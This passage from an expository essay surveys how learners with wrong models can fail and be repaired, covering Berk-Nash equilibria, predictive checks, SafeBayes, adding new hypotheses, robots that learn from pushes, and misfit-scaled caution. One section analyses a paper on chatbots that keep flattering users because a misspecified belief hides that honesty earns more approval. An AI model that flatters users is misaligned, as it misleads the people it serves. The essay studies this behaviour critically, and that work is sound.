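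Esponda and Pouzo proved that if the behaviour of Bayesian agents settles down, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium, but it may not settle. In one of their examples, a seller can charge 2 and sell 34 units on average, for a revenue of 68, or charge 10 and sell 2, for a revenue of 20. The seller knows that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, but it considers only lines less steep than the true one. If all its data come from the low price, the best-fitting line predicts sales of 10 units at the high price, for a revenue of 100, so the seller raises its price. If all its data come from the high price, every line that fits predicts a revenue of more than 50 at the low price, so the seller cuts its price again. In the only equilibrium, the seller chooses its price at random, charging 2 with probability 35/36.

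### A chatbot that flatters

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to language models. In its simplest model, a chatbot can flatter the user or correct them honestly, and the user approves or doesn't. The chatbot's belief is a single number θ. It expects users to approve of flattery with probability θ and of honesty with probability 1 − θ, so it can't represent the possibility that users usually approve of both.

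Suppose users approve of flattery 60 per cent of the time and of honesty 80 per cent of the time. If the chatbot flatters with frequency s, the value of θ that fits best is

θ = 0.6s + 0.2(1 − s).

A chatbot that always flatters estimates θ = 0.6. This estimate fits its data perfectly and implies that users would approve of honesty only 40 per cent of the time, so the chatbot continues to flatter. A chatbot that is always honest estimates θ = 0.2 and stays honest. The tipping point is s = 0.75, where s is the share of the time the chatbot flatters, so a flatterer would have to be honest more than a quarter of the time to find out that honesty works better.

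Xu and colleagues work out what happens for every pair of approval rates. The table leaves out cases where a rate is exactly one half.

| Approval rates | Chatbot with the one-number belief | Chatbot with a correct model |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty above 50%, flattery below | Honest | Honest |
| Both above 50% | Either behaviour can persist | Does whatever users approve of more |
| Both below 50% | Switches back and forth | Does whatever users approve of more |
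| Flattery above 50%, honesty below | Flatters | Flatters |

These results are proved, but only for an agent assumed to have this belief. Xu and colleagues also make the much broader claim that flattery, hallucination and deception in real language models are structural necessities, and they report that experiments on six model families, including GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, confirm their predictions. Behaviour that fits the table is consistent with the assumed belief but doesn't establish that a language model holds it. The reward model in standard chatbot training scores each response separately, so it can represent users who like both flattery and honesty. The paper shows how flattery could persist even where honesty earns more approval, but not whether real chatbots flatter for this reason.

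Their remedy, "subjective model engineering", is to design the agent's beliefs so that they can never justify unsafe behaviour. This is one way to secure the model family, and it requires the designer to know which beliefs to rule out.

### Comparing a model with its own predictions

Suppose the flattering chatbot has given 10,000 flattering answers and now gives 100 honest ones, of which users approve 80. The best-fitting θ moves only from 0.6 to 0.596, because the old data far outnumber the new. But the model predicted about 40 approvals, and 80 is about eight standard deviations above that. Bayesian updating does not detect this failure, but directly comparing the predicted and actual approvals would reveal it at once.

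The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi argued in 2013 that comparing a model's simulated data with the real data should be a separate stage of Bayesian analysis. In a posterior predictive check, the analyst draws parameters from the posterior, simulates data sets the same size as the real one, and compares them with it on a chosen statistic. If the real data look very unlike the simulated ones, the analyst revises the model.

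After 100 flips of the coin that strictly alternates between heads and tails, a learner that assumes independent flips has settled on a bias of about one half. Its simulated sequences contain about 50 heads, as does the real one, so a check on the number of heads finds nothing wrong. But the simulations average about 50 switches between heads and tails, with a standard deviation of 5, while the real sequence has 99, so a check on the number of switches detects the problem.

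An example from Esponda and Pouzo shows how easily someone could choose the wrong statistic. An instructor praises or criticises each student's performance, and the student then performs again. The two performances are unrelated and the feedback has no effect, but she thinks the second performance equals the first, plus or minus some effect of her feedback. She dislikes giving insincere feedback, so it carries a penalty that grows with the performance's distance from average. If the penalty is twice that distance, measured in standard deviations, she ends up criticising 81 per cent of students, including many who did well. The students she criticises do 0.33 standard deviations better the next time, and those she praises do 1.43 worse. Both changes are only a return to the average, but they match her model's predictions exactly.

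Her model would therefore pass a check on these averages. It also predicts that among the students she criticises, those who did best the first time will do best the second time, but a plot of second performances against first ones would show no relation.

White's 1982 paper on maximum likelihood included a more automatic test. The test estimates the precision of a fitted parameter in two ways that agree if the model is correct. With data on enough bus waits, the planner's exponential model would fail this test.

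A failed check shows that the model is wrong but not which model would be right. With enough data, almost every model fails some check, so someone also has to judge which failures matter. Gelman and Shalizi leave both decisions to the analyst. A system that repairs itself would need its own way to make them.

### Learning more slowly

A Bayesian learner with a wrong model can settle on something worse than the closest member of its model family. Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen demonstrated this in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014). They gave a learner a choice of linear regressions with different numbers of variables. All of these models assumed that the noise had the same spread everywhere, but about half the data points lay exactly on the true line and the rest were noisy.

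The model family contained the correct line, and only its assumption about noise was wrong. Yet as data accumulated, the posterior favoured models with more and more variables, most of them irrelevant, and the predictions got worse. The usual theorems about misspecified Bayesian learners don't rule this out, because their conditions don't hold for this ordinary regression model.

Grünwald and van Ommen suggest making the learner respond less strongly to data. They raise the likelihood in Bayes' rule to a power η, called the learning rate:

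posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η.

With η = 1 this is the ordinary rule, and with η = 0 the learner ignores the data. In the earlier example of a fair coin and a learner that allows only biases of 1/3 and 2/3, a surplus of 100 heads gave odds of 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. With η = 0.01 the odds would be 2 to 1. But a fixed η only postpones the overconfidence. After 100 million flips a surplus of 10,000 is typical, and even with η = 0.01 it gives odds of 2¹⁰⁰ to 1.

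Their method, SafeBayes, therefore chooses η from the data. For each candidate value, it goes through the observations in order and measures how well a hypothesis drawn at random from the current posterior would predict the next one. It picks the value with the lowest total loss. This differs from scoring the posterior's averaged prediction, which can be good even when the individual hypotheses are poor. When the posterior is spread over many such hypotheses, SafeBayes tends to choose a small η.

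Grünwald and van Ommen call the results on their data quite encouraging. The method protects a learner from drawing strong conclusions from a wrong model, but it doesn't change the model family, so the learner can at best find the member closest to the truth.

### Adding hypotheses later

Repairing the family means adding hypotheses that weren't there at the start, which a standard Bayesian can't do. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed an "open-minded" Bayesianism that can. It builds on the philosopher Abner Shimony's idea that scientists should spread their belief over the hypotheses someone has seriously proposed and reserve some for a "catch-all" that covers everything nobody has thought of yet.

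In the simplest version, the learner ignores the catch-all until someone proposes a new hypothesis, then gives that hypothesis some probability and scales down the others. If two hypotheses have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and a new one gets 0.5, the old ones fall to 0.35 and 0.15.

de Heide (2021), in *Bayesian learning*, asks whether such a learner still converges on the truth once someone has proposed the true hypothesis. It does if the number of new hypotheses is finite, because after the last one the learner is an ordinary Bayesian with a grain of truth. If false hypotheses keep arriving, it may not. Suppose a coin is fair and the learner already has that hypothesis. Every so often, someone proposes that the next flip is certain to be heads, and the learner gives this a probability of 20 per cent. Even if all the remaining probability is on the truth, the forecast for heads is 0.6 each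 time this happens, and it never settles at 0.5.

One safeguard is to take each new hypothesis's prior probability from the catch-all, which has only a limited amount. Wenmackers and Romeijn's "hybrid" version does this, but de Heide shows that it can also fail. People usually propose hypotheses after seeing the data, so a new hypothesis can fit the past perfectly just because someone designed it to. After 20 flips of a fair coin, the true hypothesis assigns the observed sequence a probability of about one in a million, while a hypothesis designed to fit that sequence assigns it a probability of 1. With a prior of only one in a million, the false hypothesis therefore ends up about as probable as the true one. After 100 flips, a far smaller prior is enough, so people can keep adding such hypotheses without ever exhausting the catch-all.

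de Heide's solution is a "forward-looking" learner, which gives a new hypothesis no credit for old data. It treats the newcomer as having predicted the past exactly as well as the learner itself did, so the newcomer starts with just the share it took from the catch-all and can gain more only by predicting what comes next. Once someone has proposed the truth, this learner's forecasts of the next observation converge on the correct probabilities, even if false hypotheses never stop arriving.

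The drawback is that a true hypothesis also gets no credit for explaining the past. This may delay learning only a little. For example, a new hypothesis that starts at a probability of 1 per cent and predicts every coin flip correctly, against rivals that give each flip a probability of one half, becomes the most probable after seven flips. More importantly, the theory explains what to do with a new hypothesis but not when a learner should look for one or where a good one would come from.

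### Corrections that make no sense to a robot

People can warn a system that its model is wrong and give it new hypotheses. In 2018 Andreea Bobu and colleagues, including Dragan, studied a robot arm that learns from people who push it while it moves. The robot represents what the person wants as a weighted sum of features, such as the arm's height above the table and its distance from a laptop. If someone pushes the arm for a reason those features don't capture, an ordinary learner will still find the weights that best explain the push, and so learn a preference the person doesn't have.

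Their robot also estimates how well its features can explain each push. Suppose someone shoves the arm hard to one side to keep it away from a sleeping cat, and the arm happens to drop by a centimetre. If the person had only wanted the arm lower, a gentle downward push would have been enough. The extra effort suggests that the person wanted something else, so the robot barely changes its weights. In tests with people, this reduced unintended learning when a feature was missing.

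The approach resembles the check by Milli and colleagues, in which orders that no reward can explain are a sign of missing features. The robot can yield to the push without learning from it. But a clumsy push and a push about a missing feature look alike, and ignoring the second means ignoring something the person cares about. In 2021 Bobu and colleagues added a way to repair the model. When the robot's features can't explain a push, it asks the person to teach it a new one by moving the arm from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak. A small neural network learns the feature from these movements, and the robot adds it to its list of features.

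Other learners query a person when their hypotheses disagree. Taylor and colleagues describe one type, KWIK ("knows what it knows"), which answers only when all its plausible hypotheses give the same answer. They illustrate the need for this with an old story about a network trained to tell Soviet from American tanks. All the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on sunny days and all those of American tanks on cloudy days, so the network learned to classify by brightness. A KWIK learner with one hypothesis about tanks and another about brightness would query a person when shown a photograph of an American tank in the sun.

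If all the learner's hypotheses were about brightness, they would agree, and it would give the wrong answer without asking. The guarantees for these learners require one of the hypotheses to be correct. In 2016 Taylor and colleagues wrote that an ideal learner would notice when none of its hypotheses fits, and listed this as an open problem. A version that allows for a family with no correct hypothesis already existed, but the number of questions it asks can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for linear hypotheses.

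### Caution that grows with misfit

An agent that can't repair its model could at least trust it less. Lanzani combines a measure of how badly the agent's models have explained the past with a decision rule that the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced in 2001. For a single model q, their rule values an action a at

min over p of { E_p[u(a, y)] + (1/λ) · D(p ‖ qₐ) },

where u is the agent's payoff, y is the outcome, and qₐ is the distribution of outcomes that the model predicts for a. An imaginary opponent may replace qₐ with any other distribution p, but pays a penalty that grows with the divergence from qₐ. When λ is close to zero, the penalty is so high that the agent in effect trusts the model. When λ is very large, the agent prepares for the worst outcome that the model allows at all. Unlike a credal set, this rule has no sharp boundary between distributions that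 count and distributions that don't.

Lanzani's agent averages these values over its posterior and sets λ according to the evidence:

λₜ = LLRₜ / (c·t).

Here t is the number of rounds so far and c is a constant. LLRₜ is the log of the highest probability that any distribution in a much wider set gives to the data, divided by the highest probability that any of the agent's own models gives to it. If one of those models is right, LLRₜ/t shrinks to zero and the agent comes to behave like an ordinary Bayesian. If they are all wrong about the data the agent sees, LLRₜ/t approaches the divergence of the best model from the truth, and the agent stays cautious.

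In one of Lanzani's examples, an agent can bet 1 on heads, bet 1 on tails, or stay out. The coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, but in the agent's only two models the chance of heads is 90 or 40 per cent. The 40 per cent model is closer to the truth, with a divergence of 0.081, so an ordinary Bayesian ends up betting on tails. It expects to win 0.2 a round but loses 0.2 on average. For Lanzani's agent, λ approaches 0.081/c. With c = 0.5, the agent values the bet on tails at 0.12 and still takes it. With c = 0.1, it values the bet at −0.19 and stays out. It switches at c = 0.2, where the imaginary opponent picks the true distribution.

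Lanzani proved that for any decision problem of this kind and any margin ε, there is a value of c that gives the agent two guarantees:

- Its long-run average payoff is at least maxₐ min_y u(a, y) − ε, which means that it does almost as well as the action with the best worst outcome. In the coin example, that action is staying out.
- If one of its models is close enough to the truth, it does at most ε worse than an ordinary Bayesian with a nearly correct model might do.

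In some problems, no rule can give both guarantees if its caution becomes negligible relative to the average misfit or outgrows it.

The theorem doesn't give the value of c, which depends on the problem. It also assumes that the agent knows its payoffs and that each action has a fixed distribution of outcomes, so no action can do permanent damage. The second guarantee is limited, because even a Bayesian with a correct model can keep choosing a worse action if it never tries the better one. The worker whose bills all show a tax rate of 50 per cent sees no misfit, so her λ falls to zero and she goes on earning too much. The chatbot that always flatters goes on flattering for the same reason.

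In Lanzani's full version of the tax example, the worker also misjudges how much the rate varies at random. Her model then fits imperfectly, and her caution leads her to work as much as an ordinary Bayesian would, or less. He links this to a survey in which about 40 per cent of people held beliefs that fit a flat rate, but fewer acted on them. But caution doesn't always help. Lanzani finds that it can make a buyer's mistake larger when the buyer overlooks the connection between a seller's asking price and what the goods are worth.

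The agent may also never settle on one policy. Lanzani describes a central bank whose models fit the results of a conservative policy well. The good fit makes the bank less cautious until it tries a more aggressive policy, whose results its models fit badly, so it becomes cautious again and returns to the conservative one. Because the bank's evidence of misfit comes from its own choices, a period of safe choices can make it overconfident.

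### Errors that leave no trace

All these methods work only if the wrong model predicts something badly. They can miss a serious error, as in the case of the student advisers' chatbot, whose raters disagreed about whether to mention a grant. Its reward model reproduces the pooled choices exactly, so it would pass a predictive check on new comparisons of the same kind. Lanzani's measure of misfit would go to zero, and the agent would trust its estimate of what people value.

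Adding the right hypothesis isn't enough either. Suppose a system assumes that a smoker wants to smoke, and someone adds the correct hypothesis, that he wants to quit but gives in every time. If the system gives the new hypothesis a probability of 10 per cent, it will still give it 10 per cent after watching him for 20 years, because both hypotheses predict the same behaviour.

Sometimes a different kind of data exposes the error. If the raters' incomes were recorded, the reward model would have to account for the large difference between the two groups' choices. In such cases people can measure the missing variable, and the designers only have to think of doing so.

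The system could ask the smoker what he wants, and he might say that he wants to quit. To learn from his answer, it needs an assumption about how what people say relates to what they want. If it assumes that he answers honestly, it will conclude that he wants to quit, but if it assumes that he says what others hope to hear, he may still want to smoke. Checking how well the system predicts his answers wouldn't show which assumption is right, because both can predict the same words.
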